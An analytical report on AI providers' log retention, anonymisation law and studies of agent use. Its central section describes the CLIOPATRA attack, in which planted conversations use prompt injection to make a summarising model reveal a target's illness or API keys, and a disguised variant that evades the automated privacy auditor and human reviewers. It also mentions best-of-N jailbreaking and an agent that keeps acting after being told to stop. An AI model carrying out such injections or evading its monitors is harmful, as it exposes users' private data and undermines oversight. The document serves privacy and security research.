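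The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous information. In a 2014 joint opinion, Europe's data-protection authorities named three risks that anonymisation must remove: "singling out" a person, "linkability" between records, and "inference" of new facts about someone. A national count of irreversible actions should meet that standard easily. However, the exemption covers only the finished total. The provider still processes personal data while it counts, so it needs a legal basis, and every log it keeps remains subject to the GDPR.

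Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the company as the "data processor" for its API, a legal role in which it handles personal data on a business customer's instructions. A provider in that role could count the bookkeeping agent's payments for its own purposes only if the deployer agreed or a law required it.

European governments can also demand records. Since 18 August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has let authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation applies to services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, which probably includes a chatbot that keeps a history but not an API that stores nothing.

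### How long providers keep records in 2026

AI companies usually keep business requests for no more than 30 days. OpenAI may keep API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, according to a copy of its terms at ConductAtlas. Microsoft's Azure service had the same limit for OpenAI's models in early 2025, according to Microsoft Q&A (2025). Companies usually keep consumer chats until the user deletes them, and OpenAI and Anthropic then take up to 30 days to erase them. In 2025, Google deleted consumers' Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but kept chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them.

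Records of agents can last much longer. Anthropic's documentation, as it stood on 4 December 2026, gives these periods:

| Record | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary API request and response | Up to 30 days |
| Session of an agent hosted by Anthropic (Claude Managed Agents) | Until the customer deletes it |
| Business transcript of a Claude Code or Cowork session on a user's own computer, available through the Compliance API | Six years, unless the business has set another period |
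| Business transcript of a Cowork session in the cloud | No default limit |
| Chat or session flagged by safety systems | Up to two years |

Businesses can use the Compliance API to retrieve records of what their staff have done, and these records are kept for six years by default. That is 73 times as long as the 30 days for an ordinary API request, and the records are more revealing. Some businesses need to keep records for a long time for audits, but defaults like this are still a better target for data minimisation than a quarterly count.

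Traces of a conversation may also remain after it is deleted. Some chatbots store their memory of a user as lists of numbers, and personal information in this form can be hard to remove, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

### How zero data retention works

Suppose the bookkeeping firm has a zero-retention contract with Anthropic. Anthropic's servers process each request, return the next tool call and store neither. The agent can carry on because the firm's software keeps the task's history and sends it with every request, so only the firm has a record of the session.

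This works for tools that run on the customer's own machines, such as a browser that the agent controls. It doesn't work for features that need Anthropic to store data between requests, so the contract excludes hosted agents, uploaded files and code that runs on Anthropic's servers. The API doesn't usually block these features, so a firm that adds one to its agent can create stored records without noticing.

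Zero data retention has other exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and the law can require it to keep others. Anthropic says it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, even when it stores none of the text. Businesses have to apply for zero data retention, and consumers cannot get it. OpenAI's *Your data* also describes a weaker option, which removes most customer content from OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs but does not otherwise stop storage.

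### Why providers want to keep some logs

The main argument against deleting everything is that some misuse is invisible in a single request. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each may look like an ordinary mistake or an odd question, and the attack is visible only across the whole series. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives another example, stolen passwords, which a provider may notice only because an account's behaviour has changed.

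This argument is stronger for agents, because their mistakes can also develop over many steps. OpenAI mentions an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. If a system checked each action separately, such an action might look like a normal file edit.

The argument is convincing for short storage periods. Neither company has published how many attacks it caught only because it had kept logs, so outsiders cannot judge whether 30 days is better than seven. But the mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic limits the loss of privacy by preventing staff from reading the text by default, allowing only a few approved reviewers to see flagged material, and recording each time they do. Data minimisation permits storage that a purpose requires, but the need to spot an attack that lasts a week is a much weaker justification for keeping transcripts for six years.

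Logs also help with harms that nobody anticipated. If a new kind of fraud appears in March, a provider can search February's logs for earlier cases, which it couldn't do if it had kept only totals.

### Designs that keep less

Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed systems that look for patterns across requests without showing the text to their staff. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September 2026, a customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic and sends any warnings to the customer. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* notes that customers must still store the data. The design therefore doesn't reduce the amount of data kept, and a court could order the customer to produce it. The system should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's password, but less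 well if the customer is misusing the model, because the customer receives the warning. OpenAI's system also alerts OpenAI, which can then decide whether to act.

Meta went further in May 2026 with a WhatsApp mode that processes conversations with its assistant inside hardware that Meta cannot see into. Christakis calls it the first mass-market case of confidentiality by design, but points out that a provider cannot step in to prevent harm in a conversation it cannot see.

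For a deployment-based trigger, the most promising design is to count each irreversible action with a classifier at the moment of use, then delete the text. Each request already contains the history of the task, so the classifier has the context it needs without a stored session. The closest existing example is Anthropic's practice of keeping classifier results but not text, although Anthropic does this to enforce its rules, and the results may still be traceable to a customer.

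Such a count could satisfy the hypothetical 2 per cent rule with little loss of privacy. If the counter covered many customers, a thief or litigant who obtained it would learn only a number. A separate counter for each firm and hour would reveal more, since a single payment at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday might identify the invoice.

The provider also needs a small amount of text to measure how often the classifier is wrong. If the error rate is around 1 per cent, checking about 9,500 randomly chosen tool calls would estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. For a provider with 60 million calls in a quarter, that means keeping about one call in 6,000, and only until someone has checked it.

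However, if a regulator decides in June that cancelling an order should count as irreversible, the provider can't recalculate the figures for January to May. The provider could reduce this problem by counting narrow categories, such as payments, deletions and sent emails, which a regulator could later combine differently.

Deleting the text also does not stop anyone from changing the program. A government that can order a provider to count irreversible payments could later order it to count requests about abortion, or to report the accounts that make them. Deleting old logs still helps, because such an order could then reach only future conversations and not years of stored ones. A law that requires counting should therefore specify which actions providers must count and forbid officials from using the system to identify customers.

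## Can published summaries expose a single user?

Two research groups tested whether summaries can expose a single user in 2026 and got opposite results. One group built a copy of Clio, planted conversations in it, and learned about other people's illnesses from the summaries. The other spent two weeks with real summaries that Anthropic was about to publish and could not identify anyone. Both results are probably right, because only the first group could add text before the tool wrote its summaries.

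### How planted conversations revealed an illness

Suppose Maret asks Claude about a persistent cough and mentions her age and a past case of lung cancer. A business rival knows her age and has heard the cough, but doesn't know about the cancer.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz) describes how the rival could find out. He opens Claude accounts and plants conversations that resemble what Maret probably wrote. If Clio groups them with hers, the cluster can pass the aggregation minimum even though she is the only real person in it. The planted text also uses prompt injection to make the summarising model write her medical history into the cluster's description.

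The researchers attacked a version of Clio that they had rebuilt from its published description, not Anthropic's own system. They filled it with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models, and added 100 invented medical conversations as targets. Each target mentioned an age, a gender, some symptoms and one of 47 diseases. The attacker knew the list of possible diseases.

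One version of the attack always names a disease, guessing if the summaries don't help. With Claude models running the copy, it was right for 39 per cent of targets, compared with 22 per cent for guessing from only the age, gender and one symptom. A cautious version answers only when it finds a matching summary that names a disease. This version is more worrying because the attacker knows when to believe the result.

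| Models running the copy | Conversations analysed | Symptoms the attacker knew | Targets the cautious attack answered for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

The headline figure of 65 per cent comes from Qwen, a family of Chinese models that Clio's instructions were not designed for. About 98 per cent of the answers obtained with Qwen were correct. With Claude and one known symptom, all 17 answers were correct, while guessing got 4 of the 17 right. Seventeen correct answers are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16 per cent, so the experiment does not show that the attack is always right.

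The attack weakens as the sample grows because the planted conversations are less likely to land in the target's cluster. The researchers kept the average cluster at 50 conversations, so 1,000 conversations made about 20 clusters and 100,000 made about 2,000. With only 20 clusters to cover every subject, most medical conversations probably end up close together. With 2,000, Maret's conversation could land in any of many clusters. At 100,000 conversations, the planted text shared a cluster with 5 per cent of targets, and the attack extracted the disease of 2 per cent of targets.

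That last figure rests on two people out of 100, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per cent. Anthropic's samples are larger, at about 250,000 conversations for each study in its 2026 research pilot and a million in its 2024 study. The rate may be lower at those sizes, but the experiments did not test samples above 100,000.

Annamalai and colleagues consider even 2 per cent a serious breach, and they call analyses of 1,000 or 10,000 conversations inherently unsafe. Even a provider with millions of sessions might have only a few thousand in which an agent paid a supplier, and a separate analysis of those would be of the size at which the attack works best.

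The researchers also assumed an aggregation minimum of 50. They point to a screenshot of Clio whose smallest cluster has 51 conversations. According to Tamkin and colleagues, that screenshot shows WildChat data, so it is weak evidence about the minimum for real users. A higher minimum would make the attack harder because the attacker would have to plant more conversations, and the target's answer would be less likely to be among the 50 that the summarising model reads.

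Clio's first layer of protection, in which Claude 3 Haiku summarises each conversation, often failed even with nothing planted. The summaries kept the disease in 49 per cent of the medical targets. Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to keep moving Clio to newer models, which might resist the attack better.

One could object that Clio's instructions mention names, addresses and phone numbers but not diseases, so the researchers tried a second kind of secret, the API key, which is a password that lets software use an online service. They wrote 100 requests to build an app, each containing a company name and a key, and mixed them with 1,000 WildChat conversations. With Claude models, the attack recovered 56 of the keys. The other 44 were missing from the first summary.

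This result matters for coding agents, whose users often give them keys. However, each request also asked that the name and key appear exactly as written. This may have encouraged the model to copy them, so real users' keys might leak less often.

### Why the automated auditor missed the leaks

Clio's automated auditor did well in Anthropic's own test but failed against this attack. Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none. More than half received the best possible privacy score. Using the more powerful Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor made no difference.

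The auditor correctly explained that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender are common information, and that the diseases were generic. A description of a 52-year-old woman with a cough and a history of lung cancer could fit thousands of people. But the rival already knows which woman he is looking for and that he invented everyone else in the cluster. The auditor receives only the description, so a more capable model would have the same problem unless it could also check where the conversations came from.

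Because a human reviewer might notice a strange description, the researchers made a disguised version of the attack, which produces a description that looks like an ordinary request on another subject. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it produced an answer for 25 per cent of targets, almost as many as the undisguised version. Only about 15 per cent of its descriptions mentioned an age, gender or symptom. This suggests that reviewers would miss many of them, although it is not a direct test with reviewers.

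### Why free text leaks more than counts

Summaries can also leak when nobody attacks them. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this in a much simpler tool than Clio. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations, planted unique strings such as fake email addresses in about 60 per cent of them, and grouped all the conversations by the words they contained. When each cluster's description quoted examples from it, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained a planted string leaked at least one.

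The risk to an individual user was much lower than this suggests. Each description quoted only a few conversations, so only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (just under 3 per cent) appeared in a description.

Mehta then dropped clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an email address, a phone number or one of the planted strings. The leaks stopped, but 22 of the 54 clusters were lost. A filter designed to recognise the planted strings was almost certain to remove them, and Mehta acknowledges that it would miss a person identified by description. The experiment is good evidence that companies should not publish quotations, but we can infer little from it about Clio's leak rate, because Clio paraphrases rather than quotes.

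Fixed categories, such as OpenAI's, are safer than either. Annamalai and colleagues accept that an attacker would be unlikely to extract arbitrary text from them. They suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could still use fake accounts to meet OpenAI's minimum of 100 users, then work out which label belonged to the one real user.

The invented trigger from earlier sections requires even less. A report that gives only the percentage of tool calls that were irreversible does not contain Maret's illness or her supplier's bank details. The danger comes mainly from the written descriptions a provider would use to discover new kinds of agent activity.

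### The Imperial College audit

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups commission studies through Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) and decided to publish the resulting clusters. Before publishing them, it asked specialists to attack the results, though it hired no one to attack the tool itself. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes what happened.

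The specialists came from Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab, which studies AI systems mainly by looking for ways to break them. Anthropic gave them the clusters, a document setting out the risks it wanted to prevent, and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. In the two weeks they were given, they did not identify a user or find any other violation of the document.

They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. Many unrelated people had used the project's software with Claude, and the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, because the link does not connect the project to any identifiable person or organisation. The company still plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, change how it generates descriptions, and try the same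 linking method on future releases.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a company's private tool could be exposed this way, partly because the studies left out business and API customers. A trigger for agents would have to include those customers. The bookkeeping firm sends the same background instructions with every customer's request, so a cluster of its traffic could easily repeat the firm's phrases. Anthropic would withhold that cluster if the minimum counted API accounts, because the cluster would contain only one. If the minimum instead counted the firm's thousands of customers, the cluster would pass and might reveal the firm.

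The failure to identify anyone is more impressive because AI tools can identify some people from individual transcripts. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary AI tools with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific scientific works. *AgentDoxx* (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and reported 43 verified matches, or 3.4 per cent, although the dataset has no list of true identities to check them against. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, also identified interview participants and found that an AI agent could do work that would take a human investigator hours.

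Grouping conversations probably removes much of the detail these tools rely on, such as the combination of a person's job, project and habits. The comparison is rough, since people describe their work at length in an interview but may not when they ask for help with a spreadsheet.

The audit is good evidence that someone who only reads the published clusters would struggle to identify a user. The auditors were qualified, the data came from real people, and a group that specialises in finding weaknesses had a strong incentive to report one. But the audit lasted only two weeks, and Anthropic wrote the rules, reviewed every cluster before the auditors saw it and reported the outcome itself. The auditors also received finished clusters, so they could not plant conversations.

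### What Anthropic's threat model covers

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. Anthropic updated its version after the audit. It applies to data that the company shares with outside researchers, and it treats four outcomes as harms:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude
- learning something sensitive about an identifiable person
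- attributing a fact to a small, recognisable group, such as one congregation
- linking an identifiable organisation to something it has not made public.

An attack can succeed without narrowing the data to one person. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster that an attacker traces to twenty real people. This matters little if the cluster is about swimming, but much more if it is about ending a relationship.

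Anthropic takes its definition of anonymous data from the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, published for consultation in July. The draft largely keeps the three tests from the regulators' 2014 opinion: singling out, linkability and inference. The assumed attacker is the "motivated intruder" of UK guidance, a competent person who will use any public source. Anthropic also assumes that the attacker has access to the best AI models and knows how Anthropic Insights works, including instructions much like the published ones.

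If Anthropic reports that 70 per cent of a cluster of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 per cent medium, a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it leads to one of the four outcomes above. It treats planting conversations to distort a study's findings as a research quality problem rather than a privacy problem.

The threat model covers an attacker who plants conversations to expose a target. It describes this attack as possible, but the effort required as "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker would not know what question the researcher was asking, or when to act, because Anthropic publishes the sampling dates only after a study. The planted conversations would then have to survive random sampling, form a cluster above the minimum size, and get past the automated auditor and human reviewers.

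Anthropic describes this attacker as trying to push the target into a cluster small enough to reveal something. Its threat model does not mention planted instructions that tell the summarising model what to write, which are central to the stronger attack researchers demonstrated in *CLIOPATRA*. With such instructions, even a cluster well above the minimum size can expose someone.

### Where the two sides disagree

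Neither side claims that anyone has extracted a real user's secret from Anthropic's system, and Anthropic does not deny that planting conversations could work in principle. They disagree about whether an attacker could get planted conversations through the real system with little enough effort to make the attack worthwhile.

| Obstacle | Anthropic's position | The *CLIOPATRA* researchers' answer |
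|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Planted conversations would have to survive it | Plant more, and answer only when the attack has worked |
| Minimum cluster size | Planted conversations would have to exceed it | Plant more, even without knowing the minimum |
| Automated audit | It would have to miss the description | It missed all 163 |
| Human review | It would have to miss the description too | Disguise the description |

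The researchers have a good case about the number of fake accounts, and they cite Anthropic's own evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. At their peak, they exchanged nearly 3 million messages and answers with Claude a day. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned accounts, but it counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July. This shows only that someone with money can send Claude a lot of text from fake accounts, because the operators wanted Claude's answers and weren't trying to enter a research sample.

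Sampling protects users more than that answer suggests, because the target's conversation has to be in the sample too. In the experiments, it always was. Suppose people held 100 million conversations during the sampling period and Anthropic analysed 250,000 of them. An attacker could get about 50 planted conversations into the sample by planting 20,000, which an operation like Alibaba's could easily do. But Maret's conversation would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of selection, however many conversations the attacker planted.

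If the attack then worked 2 per cent of the time, as it did with 100,000 conversations, the overall chance of exposing her would be 1 in 20,000. That chance would be higher if she had discussed her illness many times. An attacker who didn't care who was exposed could target many people at once, although Annamalai and colleagues say it is unclear whether several sets of planted conversations would interfere with each other.

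Anthropic's argument about timing is weaker, because one person can plant the conversations and another can read the results. In the researchers' scenario, an outsider plants them and a curious employee with ordinary access reads the summaries. Outside researchers could take the employee's place. They write the questions for their own studies, so a dishonest one could tell an accomplice what to plant and perhaps roughly when. Anthropic's threat model covers a planter and a dishonest researcher separately, but not the two working together. The risk would grow if Anthropic admits more research groups, which *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says the company hopes to do.

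In *Research highlight*, Damien Desfontaines, a specialist in differential privacy, criticises Anthropic for overlooking planted conversations in 2024 and argues that people should hold privacy claims to the same standard as claims about encryption. But he also thought that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic sampled its data and did not share the output publicly. The second reason stopped applying when the clusters were released in August 2026.

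Annamalai and colleagues also disagree with Anthropic on principle. They hold that privacy must protect everyone in a dataset, including people with unusual conversations, while Anthropic weighs how difficult an attack is against what the attacker would gain. EU law seems closer to Anthropic on how much risk is acceptable. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), data can be anonymous if the likelihood of identification is insignificant, for example because it would take disproportionate time, cost or effort. But Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* notes that the same draft warns companies against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, because motivation can change. Anthropic can therefore rely more safely on the difficulty of planting conversations than on how little an attacker would gain.

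### A test that could settle the practical question

To resolve the dispute, someone would have to plant conversations in Anthropic's real system, with volunteers as the targets. Another audit of finished clusters or another experiment on a copy of the system would not resolve it.

The volunteers would use ordinary Claude accounts and mention invented illnesses or business secrets, so nobody's real information would be at risk. An outside team would know a few public facts about each volunteer and try to extract the rest. The team would know nothing about the study for half the volunteers, and whatever a research partner normally knows for the other half. Anthropic would then run the study with its usual sample size, minimums and reviewers, without telling the reviewers it was a test.

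Anthropic should place the volunteers' conversations in the sample deliberately, because random selection would miss nearly all of them. It could then multiply the attack's success rate by the normal chance of selection. If the attack worked on 2 per cent of targets, a test with 150 volunteers in each half would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding no successes in a given half. Ruling out a rate of 0.2 per cent with the same confidence would take about 1,500 volunteers in each half.

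The team should also record how many accounts it opened, how many Anthropic banned and what the attempt cost. If it recovered secrets cheaply without inside knowledge, even after allowing for random selection, Anthropic would be wrong to call planting impractical. If it succeeded only by using what a partner would know, Anthropic could withhold the sampling dates from its partners, or analyse only conversations from before the partners proposed their questions.

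## How much of what agents do can providers see?

A trigger also depends on how much agent activity providers can observe. Since late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity (which makes an AI search engine and a web browser) have published studies of how people use their agents. The studies describe individual actions fairly well, but they follow complete sessions only inside the companies' own products and contain little about the actions' results.

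### What a million tool calls showed

In a study of API traffic published in February 2026, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of tool calls are irreversible. Claude read each sampled call with the deployer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, then scored its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant the action could cause substantial harm. The autonomy score was low if the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions and high if it was operating independently. The researchers then clustered similar calls and averaged the scores in each cluster.

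| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals API keys inside ordinary-looking software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
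| Checking that computer systems are healthy | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most calls were low-risk, and few clusters combined high risk with high autonomy. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score, so that its scores could reflect factors nobody had thought to list. As a result, the scores are mainly useful relative to one another. A regulator could use them to compare the risk of different activities, but could not sensibly use a fixed score, such as an average risk of 3, to trigger a response.

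Averages can also hide the actions that matter most. Cryptocurrency trading scored lower for risk than fixing websites, although a trade is usually harder to undo. If 97 of every 100 calls in the trading cluster only looked up prices and scored 2, and the other three placed large trades and scored 9, the average would be about 2.2.

Nearly 50 per cent of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field had more than a few per cent. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. When its staff checked Claude's labels, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when nobody was. For example, an agent that moderates online comments handles a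 lot of human writing unsupervised. But people may review an agent's work in systems that Anthropic cannot see, so the true share could be higher than 73 per cent.

A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. To explain the difference, Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users, who supervise less closely, may give agents the harder tasks.

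A sample of tool calls gives more weight to agents that make many of them. In coding sessions analysed by SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, the average session had about 92 tool calls, and one in a hundred had more than 1,200. Suppose half of all API calls came from coding sessions of 92 calls and the other half from sessions of six, like the bookkeeping agent's. Coding would account for half of the calls but only about 6 per cent of the sessions. Anthropic cannot calculate the real share of sessions, because it cannot count API sessions.

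The same uncertainty affects the irreversible share. If API sessions also averaged 92 calls, 0.8 per cent would mean about three irreversible actions for every four sessions. A few payment agents might account for nearly all of them, or most sessions might include one. The published percentage is the same in both cases, though a regulator would probably want to respond to them differently.

### How long agents work without a person

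Anthropic can measure the length of each turn in Claude Code, which is the time the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and that figure barely changed over several months. Only the longest turns, about one in a thousand, had nearly doubled in length by January 2026.

Anthropic thinks those turns may have become shorter after mid-January because the number of users doubled by mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and because people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work. Turns can also become shorter when a faster model does the same work in less time, or when an agent divides a job among several subagents that work at once. Turn length could therefore fall while agents were doing more, and a trigger based on it could miss the increase.

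Anthropic contrasts these turns with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and concludes that people let models do less by themselves than the models could handle. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang".

The gap may be real, but comparing the two figures is poor evidence of its size, because METR measures task difficulty and Anthropic measures elapsed time. A model that took 40 minutes to complete a task that takes a person five hours would be working at the limit METR measured, but would still appear in Anthropic's data as a 40-minute turn. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences and nobody for the model to consult, whereas in Claude Code the model stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

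Changes in how people supervise the agent are better evidence that use can change without a new model. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, although some users may just have changed a default setting they disliked.

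Anthropic argues from this that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. The invented trigger's response would require approval only for payments and deletions. Programmers can test code before they release it, so their habits may be a poor guide to how closely people should supervise an agent that moves money.

### Browser agents and newer studies

Consumers use agents very differently from API customers. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) used data from 9 July to 22 October 2025 to study Comet, a Perplexity browser with a built-in agent that can send emails, book flights and buy things. They counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, which excluded plain web searches.

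In a sample of 100,000 agent users, 36 per cent of requests concerned productivity, such as editing documents and managing email, 21 per cent learning, 16 per cent media and 10 per cent shopping. More than half of requests were personal. A trigger based only on business API traffic would miss this activity.

The number of users was also a poor guide to the amount of use. People who had access to Comet from its first day were 4.3 per cent of users but made 18.9 per cent of the agent requests. On average, each made nine times as many requests as someone who joined when the browser opened to everyone in October.

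A later study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), covers Computer, a more general Perplexity agent. In cases where the same user had sent nearly the same first request to Computer and to Perplexity's search assistant, Computer worked alone for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the search assistant.

Yang's post, also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, gives more detail on the same three months, 27 February to 27 May 2026. Computer paused to consult the user in 38 per cent of sessions, most often for approval, and users stopped it in only 3.7 per cent. Computer used connectors, which link it to outside services, in 7.9 per cent of sessions, and those sessions averaged 15 connector calls each. Irreversible actions in this product may be concentrated in a similarly small share of sessions, although many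 connector calls only read data.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 per cent of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average and sometimes over 100. Experts delegated more than beginners, getting about 12 actions from each instruction compared with about five.

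The work changed over those seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. Operating software, which includes deploying and running it, rose from 14 to 21 per cent, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20 per cent. The rise in operating software matters for a trigger because a mistake in a live system can affect customers before anyone notices, while a bad edit to a file is usually easy to reverse.

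OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, spread even faster. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that its weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. By then it had over 5 million weekly users, about 20 per cent of whom were knowledge workers outside software development, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Business use has grown most outside engineering. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, it has increased 108-fold among legal staff and 41-fold in sales since February, compared with fivefold in engineering, where many people already used Codex.

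Johnston and colleagues also used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that users gave Codex. They used a 0.1 per cent sample of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The share of individual users who sent at least one task of more than eight hours rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent in May 2026. This measure is closer to METR's than Anthropic's turn lengths are, because it estimates human working time, as METR's does. However, it counts tasks whether or not Codex completed them.

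They also report that about 60 per cent of Codex turns used at least one external tool in the week before 11 June 2026, as did about 22 per cent of ChatGPT turns. Counting only the users of "agent" products such as Codex would therefore omit every action that an agent took inside an ordinary chat.

The newest provider study, which Anthropic published on 5 November 2026, is narrower and covers 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis accounted for 48.1 per cent of the Claude Code sessions. The 0.8 per cent estimate of the irreversible share is about a year old, and no provider appears to have published a newer one.

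Figures like these can change a lot in a year. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found that growth rate among OpenAI's researchers, measuring their use by what it would cost at API prices. Few organisations are likely to match it, but even three months at that rate would multiply use by eight.

The definition of a risky action can change the result even more than the date does. In Anthropic's 2026 research pilot, a Stanford University group found that people gave Claude consequential tasks in over half of conversations, counting any work that affects others or is hard to undo. This is compatible with 0.8 per cent of tool calls being irreversible. A letter that threatens to sue a supplier is consequential, but the user can delete the draft until someone sends it.

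### What the logs leave out

Every study of provider logs has gaps, and most of them would make a count of irreversible actions too low.

| What is missing | Why | Effect on a count of irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| How API actions fit together | Requests have no dependable link between them | The total may be right, but nobody can tell ten agents making one payment each from one agent making ten |
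| Whether an action was real | A test can send exactly the same text | Too high |
| Later human review | Approval happens in the deployer's or customer's own systems | Too high, if a reviewer cancels some actions |
| Some business customers | Contracts and privacy policies keep them out of certain studies | Too low |
| Agents that run with nobody present | Some studies cover only interactive sessions | Too low |
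| Text the provider did not keep | Zero data retention, or routine deletion | Too low, unless a classifier counted the action as it happened |
| Agents on other companies' models | Each provider has only its own traffic | Too low |
| Open-weight models run privately | No request leaves the owner's computers | Too low |

For the Comet study, Yang and colleagues left out business and government users, people who had deleted their accounts or opted out of having their data kept for training, and anyone who was logged out or browsing in incognito mode. These exclusions are sensible privacy protections, but they also remove some of the behaviour a safety regulator cares about most, since someone planning a fraud has good reason to use incognito mode. The researchers also dropped the rare requests that triggered more than one call to the browser agent or an outside application, because they wanted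 each request to have one clear purpose. This might have excluded, for example, a request to check an order, pay for it and email the supplier.

Unattended agents are a more serious omission. Anthropic acknowledges that its study of 400,000 sessions leaves out non-interactive use, which is "a substantial share of activity". Johnston and colleagues also excluded turns that ran as part of automated scripts when they measured how long Codex runs each day. The most detailed evidence about how people supervise agents therefore comes from sessions where someone was present. The February sample of API calls can include unattended agents, but it cannot show whether someone checked their work later.

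Tests create the opposite problem, because they can look risky when they are harmless. Anthropic believes they explain many of its riskiest clusters. Asking customers to label their tests would help with honest companies, but thieves could label real thefts as tests.

An agent's name does not always reveal which company's model is behind it. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an engineer at a large technology company who used Claude Code to repair databases. Over 27 sessions, the agent made about 3,000 tool calls, roughly two thirds of them to the command line. The engineer's company sent the agent's model requests through its own internal platform, and an open-weight model answered most of them. Anthropic built Claude Code, but its models handled at most a minority of the work.

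Nobody knows how much agent activity takes place on private models. Public collections of coding sessions provide some information, though *AgentLogs* (2026), which contains 28.5 million tool calls from the code-hosting site GitHub, has no record of the model for a quarter of its sessions. A trigger could also increase the share of activity that providers can't see. If every payment needed a person's approval once the 2 per cent level was crossed, some deployers would have a reason to move their payment agents to a model on their own servers. The provider's figure would then fall even though agents were doing the same things as before.

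### Why aggregation minimums can hide a new danger

A provider's published results may omit even activity that its logs record. Anthropic excluded clusters with too few tool calls or too few customers, and it acknowledges that its analysis will not show tasks performed by only a small number of customers. This rule protects a customer such as the furniture maker if its agent does something unusual, but it also hides a dangerous new use while few people have discovered it, when a warning would be most valuable.

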